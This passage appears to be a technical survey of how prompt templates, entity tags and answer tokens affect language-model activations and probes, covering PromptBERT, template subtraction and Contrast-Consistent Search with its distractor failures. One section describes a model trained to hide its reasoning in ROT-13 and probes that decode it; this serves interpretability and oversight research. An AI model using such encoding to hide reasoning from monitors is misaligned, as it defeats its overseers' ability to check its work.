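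But this does not show that the activations for the plain sentence contain a representation of the pair. The model processes the tags at every layer, and at their positions it can combine information from the two names and the words around them. The representation may form at the tags, which the plain sentence lacks.

### Why fine-tuning obscures the difference

All the comparisons so far are between models fine-tuned separately on each input format. Training adjusts a model's weights to its input format, so the tagged and untagged versions end up with different weights. The model trained on tagged text may have learned to gather information about a relation at the opening tag even if the original BERT never did. The scores show what BERT can learn to compute from tagged text, which may differ from what it computed before fine-tuning.

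In *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, Griffiths and Musolesi (2026) trained small left-to-right models and tested whether each could find the words in a sentence that answer a question such as "Who took a walk?" In the largest model, F1 was 44.7 when they froze the layers and 65.8 when they fine-tuned everything. A model with random, untrained layers scored 26.1, so fine-tuning added slightly more to the score than the original training had.

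Freezing the model avoids this problem, but a new token such as [E1] then keeps its random input vector, since only training can give it a meaning. In a fully frozen model, the token still shifts positions and receives attention, but the model has never learned that it marks an entity. Signs such as "$" have learned vectors, but these reflect their ordinary uses. Griffiths and Musolesi had a similar difficulty because their models had never seen the separator used between a question and a sentence, so they kept the tokens' input vectors trainable. In a stricter test, they trained only the separator's vector and the final layer that selects the answer.

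The choice of symbol can matter even after fine-tuning. In *An Improved Baseline for Sentence-level Relation Extraction*, Zhou and Chen (2021) compared new tokens with punctuation marks as entity tags on TACRED. When the tags also stated each entity's type, RoBERTa scored 71.0 with new tokens and 74.6 with punctuation and ordinary words. BERT-large scored 72.9 with new tokens and 72.7 with punctuation and ordinary words. Both formats give the same information about the entities, so the comparison amounts to a template-swapped control.

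### Tags that state the entity type

A *typed marker* shows an entity's type as well as its position, for example by adding "person" to the tags around "Bill" and "city" to those around "Seattle". This gives the model information that may not be in the plain sentence. The types, which come from human annotators or another model, narrow down the possible relations, since a company can have a founder but a date cannot.

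In Zhou and Chen's tests on TACRED, adding entity types raised BERT's F1 by just over 3 points. On Re-TACRED, a version of the dataset with corrected labels, the gain was less than 1 point. Zhou and Chen suggest that the wrong labels in TACRED tend to agree with the entity types. If so, some of the gain on TACRED came from predicting the annotators' mistakes.

Zhong and Chen tested whether it matters when a model receives the entity types. On ACE05, with the correct entities supplied, untyped tags gave an F1 of 70.5. Giving the types directly to the classifier, after BERT had processed the sentence, raised this by 0.8 points to 71.3. Putting them in the tags instead, so that BERT could use them while processing the sentence, raised it another 1.3 points to 72.6. On SciERC, moving the types from the classifier to the tags added only 0.2 points.

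The wording of the types can also matter. In *Sentence-Level Relation Extraction via Contrastive Learning with Descriptive Relation Prompts*, Zheng and Chen (2023) wrote out each entity's type after its name, as in "(subject organization)". Switching to Zhou and Chen's punctuation format lowered F1 by 2.7 points on TACREV, another corrected version of TACRED, but by only 0.2 on Re-TACRED.

Even untyped tags may mostly provide information about entity types. In *Entity or Relation Embeddings?*, Mtumbuka and Schockaert (2023) combined the activations at the opening tags with the activation at a blank in an added sentence, "The relation between Paris and France is ...". They then replaced the tag activations with vectors from a separate model trained on entity types but not on relations. F1 on TACRED was 78.5 with the tag activations and 78.9 with the replacements, and the scores were also close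 on the other datasets. When the classifier used only the tag activations, it often predicted the relation from the entity types. For example, given a person and a place, it tended to predict that the person lived there, even when the sentence expressed no such relation.

This weakens the case that tags create a detailed representation of the relation, but not conclusively. Using only the tag activations, Mtumbuka and Schockaert's classifier scored 61.4 on TACRED, while Zhou and Chen's scored 70.7 with the same kind of tags and the same base model. A different training procedure may therefore produce tag activations that hold more information about the relation.

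### Evidence from frozen models

The most direct test would be to run the same frozen model on the same sentences with and without tags. None of the studies above does this, and such comparisons appear to be rare even in work since 2025. Recent probing studies often read activations from positions other than the tags. For example, *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) averages activations over all tokens, so it does not need tags.

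*What do you learn from context?* (Tenney, Xia and colleagues, 2019) introduced *edge probing*, in which a classifier receives only the activations within one or two chosen spans. Context improved predictions about meaning by comparatively little over a baseline that represented each word without its context. *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) applied edge probing to BERT without tags, on tasks that included the SemEval relations, and froze the weights so that training could not change BERT's activations. Scores kept improving up to the highest layers, so BERT does add usable information about relations to the activations at the entities' names, even without tags.

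Baldini Soares and colleagues tested BERT on tagged sentences from FewRel before giving it any training on relations. They compared sentences by their activations at the opening tags and chose the correct match out of five 72.9% of the time (chance is 20%). Fine-tuning raised this to 88.9%. Activations at the tags can therefore carry useful information from the surrounding text even when the model hasn't learned a meaning for the tags. But they did not run the test without tags, and the activations may have reflected little more than the types of the neighbouring names.

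A further control could keep the sentence and the first pair of tags fixed and move the second pair from "France" to "Olympics". If a frozen model's activation at "Paris" then changed in a way that predicted the new relation, the tags would be affecting what the activation encodes as well as marking which tokens the classifier should use.

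## Templates that ask what a sentence means

Tags mark part of a sentence, but researchers often need one vector for the whole sentence, called a *sentence embedding*. Search and clustering programs compare these embeddings, which should be similar when the sentences have similar meanings. Averaging BERT's activations over all tokens gives poor embeddings. *PromptBERT* (Jiang, Jiao and colleagues, 2022) instead puts each sentence into a template with a blank and reads the activation at the blank.

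### Reading a sentence at a blank

During training, BERT learns to predict words that a special MASK token has replaced. The best handwritten template in PromptBERT uses this ability: 'This sentence: "X" means MASK.' The sentence replaces X, and the activation at MASK is its embedding.

Jiang and colleagues scored embeddings on seven datasets in which people had rated the similarity of sentence pairs from 0 to 5. The score is the Spearman correlation between these ratings and the cosine similarities of the embeddings, multiplied by 100. It depends only on how the pairs are ordered, and 100 means the embeddings order them exactly as people do. Without fine-tuning, BERT scored 67.85 with the template, compared with 52.57 for the average of its last-layer activations. There is no exact marker-free control, because the plain sentence has no MASK token to read from.

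The wording made a large difference. These scores are for development data from one of the datasets.

| Template | Score |
|---|---|
| This sentence: "X" means MASK. | 73.44 |
| This sentence of "X" means MASK. | 70.19 |
| X means MASK. | 63.56 |
| X mean MASK. | 53.94 |
| X is MASK. | 47.26 |
| X MASK. | 39.34 |

Changing "mean" to "means" added almost 10 points, and replacing "of" with a colon added 3. Jiang and colleagues also raised the score from 73.44 to 80.90 by replacing the template's words with vectors that they trained while keeping BERT frozen. The vectors started from the handwritten words but didn't have to keep matching any word, so a template can work well without being readable.

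### Subtracting the empty template

The activation at MASK depends on the template as well as the sentence. To remove the template's contribution, Jiang and colleagues used empty-template subtraction:

1. Run the sentence in the template and record the activation at MASK.
2. Delete the sentence, but let the remaining tokens keep their position numbers. If the sentence had five tokens, every template token after the gap has a number five higher than it would normally have.
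3. Run this empty template and record the activation at MASK.
4. Subtract the second activation from the first.

Keeping the position numbers matters because BERT adds a learned vector for each position. It also makes the subtracted vector depend slightly on sentence length.

They tried the subtraction on two kinds of embedding. One was the activation at MASK, and the other was an average of the input vectors of BERT's 200 most probable words for the blank, weighted by their probabilities.

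| Embedding | Without subtraction | With subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| Average of predicted words | 56.19 | 60.39 |
| Activation at MASK | 67.85 | 67.43 |

The predicted words also improved. For "the man is playing the piano", BERT's top five were "piano", "music", "no", "yes" and "bass". After subtraction, they were "piano", "pianist", "pianos", "playing" and "guitar".

### Why subtraction helped only the predicted words

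The paper does not explain the mixed result, but the four-part equation from the first section may explain it. Subtracting the empty run removes the average and the marker effect, but leaves the sentence's content effect and its interaction with the template. The empty run also has its own content effect and interaction, because an empty gap is an unusual input, and subtracting these shifts every embedding by a further fixed amount. The correction therefore moves all embeddings by the same vector, apart from the small effect of length.

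Such a move can change all the cosine similarities without changing their order. Suppose the template adds 10 to the first entry of every embedding, and three sentences have the embeddings (10, 1, 0), (10, 0.8, 0.6) and (10, −1, 0). The first sentence has a cosine similarity of 0.998 with the second and 0.980 with the third. Subtracting (10, 0, 0) changes these similarities to 0.8 and −1, but the second sentence is still closer to the first than the third is. The order can change if the embeddings differ in length, or if the subtracted vector is not at the centre of the data, which may be why the score fell slightly. Subtracting the mean over many sentences would centre the data exactly.

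Predicted words are different because BERT turns its scores for words into probabilities by the same exponential step that attention uses. If the template adds 2 to the score of "nothing" for every sentence, it multiplies the odds of "nothing" by 7.4. This raises a probability of 1% to 7%, but a probability of 10% to 45%. A uniform shift in the activation therefore becomes uneven in the average of predicted words. Subtracting the template's contribution before the exponential step prevents most of this distortion.

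At MASK, removing the uniform part of the best template's effect changed the score by only 0.42 points, while the choice of wording changed it by up to 34 points on the development data. Most of the effect of wording is therefore probably in the interaction, meaning that the wording changes which information about the sentence BERT gathers at MASK, and subtracting a vector cannot correct for that.

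Jiang and colleagues ended up using the subtraction only in training, and read the trained model's embeddings without it. They fine-tuned BERT to give a sentence similar embeddings in two templates, and to give different sentences dissimilar ones. Without subtraction, the templates' markers make the two embeddings differ for reasons unrelated to the sentence. Over ten runs, subtraction raised the mean score from 78.19 to 78.54 in BERT and from 78.17 to 79.15 in RoBERTa.

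### Negated templates and unrelated words

If the template works because BERT uses the meaning of the word "means", a template with a different meaning should do worse. In *Unveiling Key Aspects of Fine-Tuning in Sentence Embeddings*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned BERT by the PromptBERT method with other pairs of templates.

| Template pair | Score after fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| X MASK. (used twice) | 76.96 |
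| Apple banana "X" cherry MASK. (used twice) | 77.50 |
| One original template, one with "does not mean" | 78.23 |
| Both original templates | 78.86 |

The negated pair scored 0.63 points below the original. The real gap may be smaller, because the original's score of 78.86 matches the best of the ten runs that Jiang and colleagues reported, and those runs averaged 78.54. Jung and colleagues conclude that the prompt's meaning cannot fully explain PromptBERT's performance.

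But this is weak evidence about what BERT does with the template before fine-tuning. Only one template in the pair was negated, and training pushed the sentence's embeddings under the two templates closer together, which BERT could achieve by learning to ignore "not". Fine-tuning also made wording less important. The bare "X MASK." template scored 34 points below the best one in the frozen model but only 1.9 points below it after fine-tuning, though the two comparisons used different data. A better test of whether the wording's meaning matters would use the negated and unrelated templates with a frozen BERT, but neither paper reports this.

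*CoT-BERT* (Zhang, Chang and Li, 2023) used negation in the opposite way, training BERT to give a sentence in a negated template a different embedding from the same sentence in the positive templates. Its final score was 79.40. Both methods succeeded, which suggests that training largely determines how the word "not" affects the embedding.

Jung and colleagues also question why subtraction helps in training. Without it, the score fell from 78.86 to 78.61 and the embeddings spread over 298 dimensions instead of 219. When they replaced subtraction with a penalty on the number of dimensions, the score was 78.93. The penalty uses no information about the template, so the benefit of subtraction in training may come partly from reducing the spread rather than from removing the template's contribution.

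Wording still matters in newer models that researchers use without fine-tuning. *Out-of-the-Box Conditional Text Embeddings from Large Language Models* (2025) compares sentences on a stated condition, such as the number of people in a picture. Its templates end with an opening quotation mark, after which the model would write its answer. A template with "means in terms of" scored 18.8, adding "in one word" raised this to 28.2, and starting with "Express this text" instead raised it to 37.3. *One Word Is Not Enough* (2025) found that the best wording for embedding single words can also vary by model.

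That study also illustrates a problem with marker-free controls. One commercial model, voyage-3, correlated with human similarity ratings at −0.07 for bare words and 0.587 with a prompt. The suggested reason is that its training data was mostly sentences. For such a model, a bare word is not a neutral baseline, so a poor result without the prompt does not show that the prompt supplied the information.

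### Filling the gap with padding

CoT-BERT also changed the subtraction. Its main template has two MASK tokens: 'The sentence of "X" means MASK, so it can be summarized as MASK.' The embedding is the activation at the final MASK. For the empty run, Zhang, Chang and Li replaced X with one PAD token for each token in the sentence. Programs use PAD tokens to make texts in a batch equally long, and the model normally cannot attend to them, but here they allowed attention to the ones that replaced X.

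This automatically gives the later template tokens the right position numbers and keeps the number of tokens available to attention the same. PromptBERT's empty run has no sentence tokens to take up attention weight, so the template's tokens can contribute more than in the full run. PAD tokens take up some of that weight, much as a matched filler does. They are not neutral either, since BERT's training did little to produce sensible activations at them.

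| Subtraction during training | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.69 | 79.87 |
| Empty gap, position numbers kept | 78.89 | 79.95 |
| Gap filled with PAD | 79.40 | 80.62 |

Padding did better in both models. However, these scores were measured after fine-tuning, and again nothing was subtracted from the embeddings at test time. They show that padding improves training, but not that it estimates the template's contribution more accurately.

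The researchers also replaced the first half of the template with an irrelevant sentence, "Penguin is a flightless bird". This version scored 78.44, slightly below the 78.83 for the second half alone, while the full template scored 79.40. The full template's advantage therefore did not come from length alone.

### Do relevant prompts improve a probe?

A template that works well for comparing sentences may not work well for training a probe. In the comparison of relevant prompts with random words described in the first section, Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Hovy wrote five prompts for each of four tasks and trained probes on eight datasets. The tasks were detecting toxicity, judging sentiment, identifying the topic and deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

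The table shows results for the last layer of BERT, averaged over tokens. The toxicity column gives F1 for toxic comments, and the other two give accuracy.

| Prompt | Toxicity | Film reviews (sentiment) | News (topic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.65 | 86.90 | 90.37 |
| Random words | 61.11 | 87.07 | 90.36 |
| About toxicity | 61.55 | 87.05 | 90.46 |
| About sentiment | 61.57 | 87.28 | 90.43 |
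| About topic | 61.09 | 86.95 | 90.38 |

Prompts about sentiment helped detect toxicity as well as prompts about toxicity did. No prompt made a noticeable difference in identifying topics. On Swahili news, lists of random English words raised the score from 67.59 to 68.64, and prompts about the topic raised it to 68.62. There was no consistent link between a prompt's relevance and its effect across models and datasets.

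They also averaged over only the comment's tokens and CLS, leaving out the template's. Prompts about toxicity then raised the toxicity score by 0.52 points instead of 0.90. More than half of the gain remained even though the probe could not read the template's positions, so the template had changed the activations of the comment itself.

These effects are tiny compared with the 34-point difference that wording made in PromptBERT. One reason may be that cosine similarity depends on every direction in the embedding, while a probe learns which directions to use. A template that only makes irrelevant differences larger can badly distort a similarity score but leave a trained probe almost unaffected. The read positions also differ, since PromptBERT reads at one token and these probes used averages. Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Hovy warn that their results may not apply to larger models trained to follow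 instructions, because they tested only BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2.

### Random words as a baseline

An empty template cannot serve as a baseline when the read position is part of the content. Fang and Marks (2025) faced this problem in *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*. They had trained a 70-billion-parameter model to write its reasoning in ROT-13, a cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet. They wanted to know whether they could still tell from its activations which person or place it was reasoning about.

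One question concerned the first American woman in space, so the model had to think of Sally Ride. To build a probe for her, the researchers put her name after an empty pair of the tags that normally enclose the model's reasoning, took the activation at the name's last token, and subtracted activations for random words. This required no training examples. They then measured the cosine similarity between the resulting direction and the activation at every token of the encoded reasoning.

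The similarity peaked where the encoded text mentioned the right concept, and it exceeded a random control by the most around layer 20. The concept's name was in plain English when the probe was built and in cipher when it was tested, so the match cannot come from shared spelling.

If the random words follow the same tags, subtracting their mean activation removes the average activation and the tags' marker effect. Using many words also avoids the empty template's reliance on a single unusual input. But the choice of words determines what is left. Random words are rarely names of famous people, so the direction for Sally Ride may partly represent "famous person". Subtracting activations for other famous people's names would make the probe more specific. Fang and Marks report that the subtraction improved the probes, but they give no scores without it and do not test the probes without the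 tags.

### Subtracting one vector from every token

In *DMDINTEL*, Joshi, Mukherjee and Utyuzhnikov (2026) ranked the words of an input by their influence on a model's classification of it, such as whether a product review is positive. They fine-tuned three chat models with 3 to 7 billion parameters and recorded the output of the MLP in one layer, not the residual stream, at each token. To apply a single correction to the whole text, they ran the chat prompt without the review, took one vector from the position just before the review would start, and subtracted it from the recorded output at every token of the review.

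In a left-to-right model, the activation at this position cannot depend on the review, which comes later. They would get essentially the same vector from the full prompt, so the separate run adds nothing. The vector leaves out any effect of the question after the review, though that question cannot affect the activations at the review's tokens either. The vector also includes whatever is specific to the one token where they read it.

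The next step fits a linear rule that predicts each token's vector from earlier ones, and extracts a few main directions from that rule. A token's score is the size of the change from the previous token's vector to its own along those directions. A constant cancels out of this change:

(current − template) − (previous − template) = current − previous

The subtraction can therefore affect the ranking only through the choice of directions. Joshi and colleagues measured what share of the words GPT-4.1 had listed as important appeared near the top of their ranking. On product reviews, leaving out the subtraction lowered this share by 2 to 4 percentage points, for example from 76% to 73% for positive reviews in Llama. On hateful posts and fake news, the share changed by at most 1 point.

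A small effect is unsurprising because the researchers chose layers where the template vector had a cosine similarity below 0.25 with the review's activations, averaged over tokens. The similarity rose in later layers, where a correction might matter more.

### When one vector is enough

A linear probe trained and tested in the same template does not need the subtraction, because its constant term can absorb a uniform shift. Subtraction can help when a researcher applies a probe to a new template or interprets the cosine similarities themselves, or when a nonlinear step follows, as with BERT's predicted words. Subtracting one vector is enough only if the interaction is small compared with the differences between texts. If the template has several versions, each needs its own vector, as with the separate means for statements followed by "Yes" and "No".

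One vector is not enough when the template affects some items more than others. *Decoupling Template Bias in CLIP* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from CLIP, a model that classifies an image by finding the class name whose vector is most similar to the image's. Putting class names into templates such as "a photo of a cat" raised average accuracy on eleven datasets from 62.12% to 64.00%. But the classifications of 4.93% of images changed from right to wrong, which implies 6.81% changed from wrong to right.

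If the template had added the same vector to every class name, each image's similarity to every class would have changed by the same amount, and the most similar class would have stayed the same. CLIP rescales its vectors to equal length, which could explain some of the changes, but the rest must come from interactions between the template and the class names. The researchers trained CLIP further instead of subtracting a vector. They filled the template with 25 words and phrases for emptiness, as in "a photo of nothing", and trained the model to make these prompts equally similar to every image.

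The results of Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Hovy are another case in which the template's effect depends on the sentence, because a uniform shift could not have changed their probes' scores. Sometimes this interaction is the purpose of the template. An embedding of a sentence with respect to colour should differ from one with respect to number by an amount that depends on the sentence. The same may apply to templates that ask whether a statement is true.

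A researcher can check the size of the interaction by running the same texts in two templates and subtracting each template's own mean. For any one text, the difference between the two corrected activations is then

interaction with template 1 − interaction with template 2

If this is negligible for every text compared with the differences between texts, one vector per template is enough to make the two sets of activations comparable. None of the studies above reports this check. The check also cannot detect an interaction that both templates share. Two templates that ask what a sentence means could change the activations in the same content-dependent way, so at least one template should be about something else.

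## Statements followed by "Yes" or "No"

When the added text is an answer, researchers want to measure how it interacts with the statement before it. "Yes" is correct after a true statement and incorrect after a false one, so if a model represents whether the answer is correct, its activation at "Yes" will depend on whether the statement is true. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) used this to sort statements into true and false without giving the probe any labels. They hoped to recover the knowledge stored in a model even when its output is false, including on questions that people cannot answer reliably.

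### Contrast-Consistent Search

Their method, *Contrast-Consistent Search* (CCS), has four steps:

1. Add both answers to each question to make a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". For film reviews, the added words can be "positive" and "negative".
2. Run both versions through the model and record the activation at the last token.
3. Normalize the two halves of the data separately.
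4. Train a linear probe that turns each normalized activation into a probability that the added answer is right.

The normalization in step 3 is

normalized activation = activation − mean activation of its half

where one half is all the "Yes" versions and the other is all the "No" versions. Without this step, the most obvious difference within each pair would be the added word itself. Burns and colleagues also rescaled each half, but found this less important.

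Training uses no labels, only a loss that the probe should make as small as possible. Write p₊ for the probe's output on the "Yes" version and p₋ for its output on the "No" version. Then, for each pair,

loss = [p₊ − (1 − p₋)]² + min(p₊, p₋)²

The first term measures *consistency*. It is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for opposite answers. Two outputs of 0.5 also add up to 1, so the second term, for *confidence*, penalizes pairs in which neither probability is close to zero.

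| p₊ | p₋ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

The final score for a question is the average of p₊ and 1 − p₋. The loss does not determine whether a high score means "yes" or "no", so the researchers reported whichever reading gave the higher accuracy.

Across ten datasets and five models, CCS had an average accuracy of 71.2%. Comparing the probabilities the models gave to the two answers reached 67.2%, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. CCS also transferred between datasets with different answer words. After training on Amazon reviews, it averaged 71.8% across the datasets, so the direction it found was not tied to one pair of words.

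Burns and colleagues then tried to mislead the models with a prefix of absurd answers, such as that the 1992 Olympics took place on the Moon. The accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while that of CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. A prefix of correct answers had a similar effect on the models' outputs, so the drop may have come from the oddness of the prefix rather than its falsehoods. This weakens the evidence that UnifiedQA still represented the correct answers internally. CCS was also robust only when applied to UnifiedQA's encoder. In the decoder, its accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%.

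### What normalization leaves

A small model of the activations shows what CCS can pick up. Let *a* be +1 if the added answer is "Yes" and −1 if it is "No". Let *t* be +1 if the statement is true and −1 if it is false. Let *b* be +1 or −1 depending on some irrelevant feature of the text, such as which of two distractor words it contains. Both versions of a question have the same *t* and the same *b*. Suppose that

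activation = M + aA + bB + abD + atC

where the capital letters are fixed vectors. The product *at* is +1 when the added answer is right, meaning "Yes" after a true statement or "No" after a false one. The product *ab* has no such natural meaning. It records whether *a* and *b* have the same sign, which is the same information as the logical operation XOR ("one or the other but not both").

In the four-part equation from the first section, M is the average, aA is the marker effect and bB is a content effect. The last two terms are interactions between the marker and the content.

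If the data are balanced, *b* and *t* average to zero in each half. The mean of the "Yes" half is then M + A, and the mean of the "No" half is M − A. Subtracting these gives

normalized activation = bB + abD + atC

Subtracting the "No" version from the "Yes" version of the same question gives

difference = 2bD + 2tC

| Term | What it records | After normalization | In the pair difference |
|---|---|---|---|
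| aA | the added answer | gone | gone |
| bB | the distractor | bB | gone |
| abD | answer and distractor combined | abD | 2bD |
| atC | whether the answer is right | atC | 2tC |

The distractor remains in the difference in the same form as truth, through its interaction with the answer. This interaction lies along D, while bB, the term along the distractor's own direction, cancels. A term for the statement's truth regardless of the answer would also cancel.

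The CCS loss does not distinguish between the two remaining terms. If a probe responds to D and ignores B and C, its inputs for the two versions of a question are equal and opposite, so its two probabilities add up to 1. As its weights grow, the probabilities approach 0 and 1, and the loss approaches zero. The same can happen with a probe that responds only to C. If D is longer than C, a probe can reach a low loss with smaller weights by following D, the distractor, so training may well arrive at that solution first.

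By the same derivation, a distractor is harmless if every text contains the same word, because *b* is then constant, abD becomes part of the marker effect, and normalization removes it. This is why Burns and colleagues, who used about nine templates per dataset, normalized each template separately. An uneven split weakens the distractor but doesn't remove it. If 80% of the texts have *b* = +1, its term in the difference becomes 2(b − 0.6)D, which still has 64% of the variance it would have in a balanced set.

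### "Banana" and "Shed"

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues tested CCS with such a distractor in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023). They made two versions of each film review by adding "the sentiment of this example is" and then either "positive" or "negative". After the answer, they added "Banana" to both versions for a random half of the reviews and "Shed" to both versions for the rest.

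They read activations at the last token in layer 30 of the 80 layers in Chinchilla, DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model. They trained 50 CCS probes that differed only in their random starting weights. They also tried two standard methods that ignore consistency. *Principal component analysis* (PCA) finds the direction along which the pair differences vary most, and k-means sorts the differences into two clusters.

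All three methods classified the reviews' sentiment well without the extra words, but accuracy fell to chance (50%) with them. PCA and k-means instead separated "Banana" from "Shed" with high accuracy, and many of the CCS probes did so perfectly.

The outcome depended on the dataset and the model. On a topic-classification dataset, PCA and k-means still mostly found the right answer in Chinchilla, because the answer was still more prominent than the distractor. T5-FLAN-XXL, a model trained to follow instructions, was less affected by the distractor, though some CCS probes still tracked it.

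Adding the words also moved the read position, the last token, from "positive" or "negative" to "Banana" or "Shed". Activations at a token usually carry a lot of information about that token, which may have made the distractor unusually strong. Putting "Banana" after every review would be a useful control, because it would move the read position in the same way but, by the derivation above, leave no distractor in the pair differences.

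A second experiment also kept the answer last. Before the question, Farquhar and colleagues randomly inserted either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", and told the model that Alice was an expert. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment, and CCS detected her opinion more reliably than it had detected the distractor words. One mention of her opinion was enough in Chinchilla, while the researchers used five for T5-FLAN-XXL.

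As the researchers point out, the probes could be detecting only whether Alice's word matches the added answer, which is the product *ab*, where *b* stands for Alice's word. The result therefore does not show that the probes found a representation of what Alice believes.

They also tested a prompt change that was the same for every item. They put instructions to be literal and careful before each question in TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Accuracy rose, especially for PCA and k-means, whether or not the instructions mentioned a professor. A fixed prefix cannot act as a distractor in the derivation, so it must have changed how strongly the activations reflected truth or some other feature of the items. Researchers have no principled way to choose between prompts without looking at the labels, and CCS was designed to avoid using labels.

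Farquhar and colleagues also proved that the problem comes from the loss itself. For any division of the questions into two groups, the loss is zero for a probe that outputs p₊ = 1 and p₋ = 0 on one group and the reverse on the other. The proof does not guarantee that a linear probe can produce these outputs, but the experiments show that it can come close for some irrelevant features.

### Do models represent such combinations in general?

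The explanation requires the model to have a direction for the combination of answer and distractor, which surprised Samuel Marks, an interpretability researcher who commented on the forum summary by Farquhar and colleagues. Both versions of a pair contain "Banana", so a probe that detected the word directly would give them the same output and have a high loss. Rohin Shah, who co-wrote the paper, replied that the probe had learned the XOR of the word and the answer, which normalization does not remove. He added that computing XORs might be especially useful to a model after "Yes" or "No", since whether the answer is right is itself the XOR of the answer and the statement's truth.

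Marks doubted that models represent arbitrary combinations like this, and ran an experiment to prove Shah wrong. In *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?* (Marks, 2024), he put "Alice:" or "Bob:" before statements about where cities are, half of which contained "not", and used labels to train probes on LLaMA-2-13B. The model has no obvious use for the combination of Alice's name and a negation, but a probe could detect it almost perfectly. When he subtracted the mean of the negated statements and the mean of the unnegated statements from their own groups, a linear probe could no longer detect the negation itself. It could still detect the combination, as the derivation predicts.

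The result was unlikely to be a product of chance in a large network, because it did not hold up in a copy of the model with shuffled weights. But it may not hold for every model. Another researcher who tried a different model reported at most 75% accuracy for the combination of a name and a review's sentiment, compared with over 90% for each alone.

Some combinations seem to be weaker than the features that make them up, since probes should otherwise fail far more often than they do. Marks found that a probe for truth trained only on statements that begin with "Alice:" transferred well to statements that begin with "Bob:". In the Alice statements, truth and the combination of truth and name are the same variable, so the probe would learn the sum of their two directions. In the Bob statements, the combination has the opposite sign, so if the two directions were equally strong, their contributions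 would cancel and accuracy would be 50%.

The combinations are probably present but weak. When the directions in Marks's data are ranked by variation, negation appears along the first, the name along the third, and their combination only from the sixth onwards. Weak combinations could arise even if the model does not use them, for example because tokens compete for attention weight.

This helps explain how such a weak term can mislead CCS. Normalization removes the strong effect of the answer, and taking the difference removes the strong effect of the distractor. Only interactions remain, so CCS has to separate truth from other interactions rather than from the features that usually dominate. This is less of a problem for an ordinary probe trained with labels, which worked well in all of Farquhar and colleagues' experiments.

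### How much of the performance comes from the loss?

Burns and colleagues had already tried methods that do not use the CCS loss. With the same contrast pairs and normalization, the top principal component of the pair differences (PCA) was right 70.1% of the time, and a search for a direction that splits the differences into two clusters was right 70.2% of the time, compared with 71.2% for CCS. Farquhar and colleagues also found that CCS and PCA agreed on more questions than two independent methods of the same accuracy would.

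The similarity has a mathematical explanation. Let X and Y be the normalized "Yes" and "No" activations measured along some direction. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, write the variance of their difference as

Var(X − Y) = E(X²) + E(Y²) − 2E(XY)

where E is the average over all questions. The squares are large when the values are far from zero, which corresponds to confidence. The last term adds to the variance when X and Y have opposite signs, which corresponds to consistency. PCA therefore looks for much the same properties as CCS, without a special loss.

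In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) removed each part of the CCS loss in turn. They read Llama-2-7B's activations at the answer token. The table gives mean accuracy in percent over 30 random starts.

| Dataset | Full loss | Confidence only | Consistency only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 100 | 100 | 66 |
| Spanish–English translation | 99 | 96 | 64 |
| City locations | 99 | 98 | 70 |
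| Amazon reviews | 93 | 94 | 67 |
| IMDb film reviews | 87 | 81 | 60 |

Consistency was the original motivation for CCS, but removing the consistency term did little harm. The confidence term mattered more because it steers the probe towards directions along which the activations vary a lot. Along a direction with almost no variation, every output is close to 0.5, so any two outputs are almost consistent.

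The CCS loss makes a bigger difference at some read positions. When Schouten and Bloem read activations at the period after the answer, the top principal component scored only 51% to 56% on city locations, comparisons and Amazon reviews, while CCS scored 92% to 98%. On city locations, the second component was right 97% of the time, so truth was still easy to read but was no longer the largest difference. The simplest method's success therefore depends on both adding an answer and reading the activations at that answer.

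### Normalizing within clusters

The derivation suggests normalizing only across texts with the same distractor, because *b* would then be constant and subtracting the means would remove abD. But a researcher usually doesn't know which distractors are present. Laurito and colleagues therefore average the two activations in each pair, group similar averages with a clustering program, and normalize the "Yes" and "No" versions separately within each group.

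Averaging a pair cancels every term that contains *a* and leaves M + bB, so the pairs should group by distractor. Subtracting the means within each group removes the answer, the distractor and their combination. This leaves atC and any effect the distractor has on how the model represents correctness.

They repeated the random-word experiment with film reviews and Mistral-7B. The table shows accuracy on the reviews' sentiment.

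| Method | Ordinary normalization | Within clusters |
|---|---|---|
| CCS | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| Top principal component | 0.51 | 0.81 |

A probe trained with labels scored 0.94. Laurito and colleagues normalized by cluster only during training and applied ordinary normalization to the test data, so the probes were tested without the correction. Accuracy also improved on average when the distractor was Alice's stated opinion.

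The method can remove truth along with the distractor, because the pair average can contain both. A film review's sentiment is a property of the review itself, so a model may represent it regardless of which answer follows. In the derivation, this would be a term tT, which averaging does not cancel. If the clusters separated positive from negative reviews, *t* would be constant within each cluster, and normalization would remove the term the researcher wants to keep. The improved scores show that normalization did not remove most of the signal, but some loss could account for part of the remaining gap to 0.94.

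Clustering also works only on distractors strong enough to form groups. Laurito and colleagues say it does not solve the problem of distinguishing what a model knows from what the model represents a character as knowing. That problem may be hard to study even in simple cases. Farquhar and colleagues described Alice as an anti-capitalist who always gives the wrong answer when a text is about a company, and almost half of their CCS probes on Chinchilla matched her answers. Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce this result in three other models, where CCS gave mostly correct answers with either kind of normalization.

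### Ranking all the contrasting directions

CCS finds a single direction, which can depend on the random start. On SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, the accuracy of Schouten and Bloem's CCS probes ranged from 49% to 90%. EleutherAI, a research group, also reported that CCS results can vary widely between runs, datasets and models, and proposed a direct calculation to replace repeated training.

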